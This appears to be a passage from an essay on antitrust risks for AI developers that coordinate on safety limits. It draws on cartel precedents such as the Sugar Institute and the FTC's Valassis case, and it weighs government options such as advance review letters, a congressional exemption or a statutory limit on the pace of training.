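The heat stabilizer producers had legal reasons for using an outsider. According to European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015), a member that supervised the others risked being treated as the ringleader and losing its chance of immunity. Despite this arrangement, one of the producers reported the cartel.

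Official encouragement gives companies little protection. Before the Sugar Institute was founded, its lawyer consulted the Justice Department. William Donovan, the head of the antitrust division, said he had no objection but warned that this did not rule out a later prosecution, and in 1931 the department sued. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord likewise does not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act. Even if his administration never sued, a state or a customer could.

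### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei and Altman appeared to disagree in September 2026 about the need for government support. Amodei thought that some forms of coordination would require it. Huamani and Chan reported that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

Both can be right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI can admit evaluators, test its models more thoroughly or delay a release without anyone's permission, as long as it decides alone. It probably cannot agree with Anthropic and Google that none of them will train a larger model before June. Altman's position therefore supports the steps each company can take by itself, but it does not remove the obstacle to a shared limit on pace.

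Even a public offer to slow down if others do may carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, because an executive had described on a call with investors how the company would price if its only rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A developer takes less risk if it addresses its proposal to the government, since American law generally protects competitors that lobby together for a new rule.

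Governments could help in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, by letter, that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could exempt a defined set of agreements from antitrust law. It could also set the limit itself, as Amodei proposed in November, so that developers would be following a law instead of an agreement among themselves. This last option would raise the fewest legal problems but take the longest.

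An exemption would worry smaller developers. If the largest companies could write safety rules together without fear of a lawsuit, they might choose rules that only they could afford, such as requiring a permanent team of evaluators at every company. They might also use the meetings to discuss prices or customers. Congress could reduce these risks by exempting only named safety measures for a few years, requiring officials to attend the meetings, and publishing the rules for comment before they took effect. Smaller competitors would still have to trust those officials to notice when a safety rule mainly protected the companies that wrote it.
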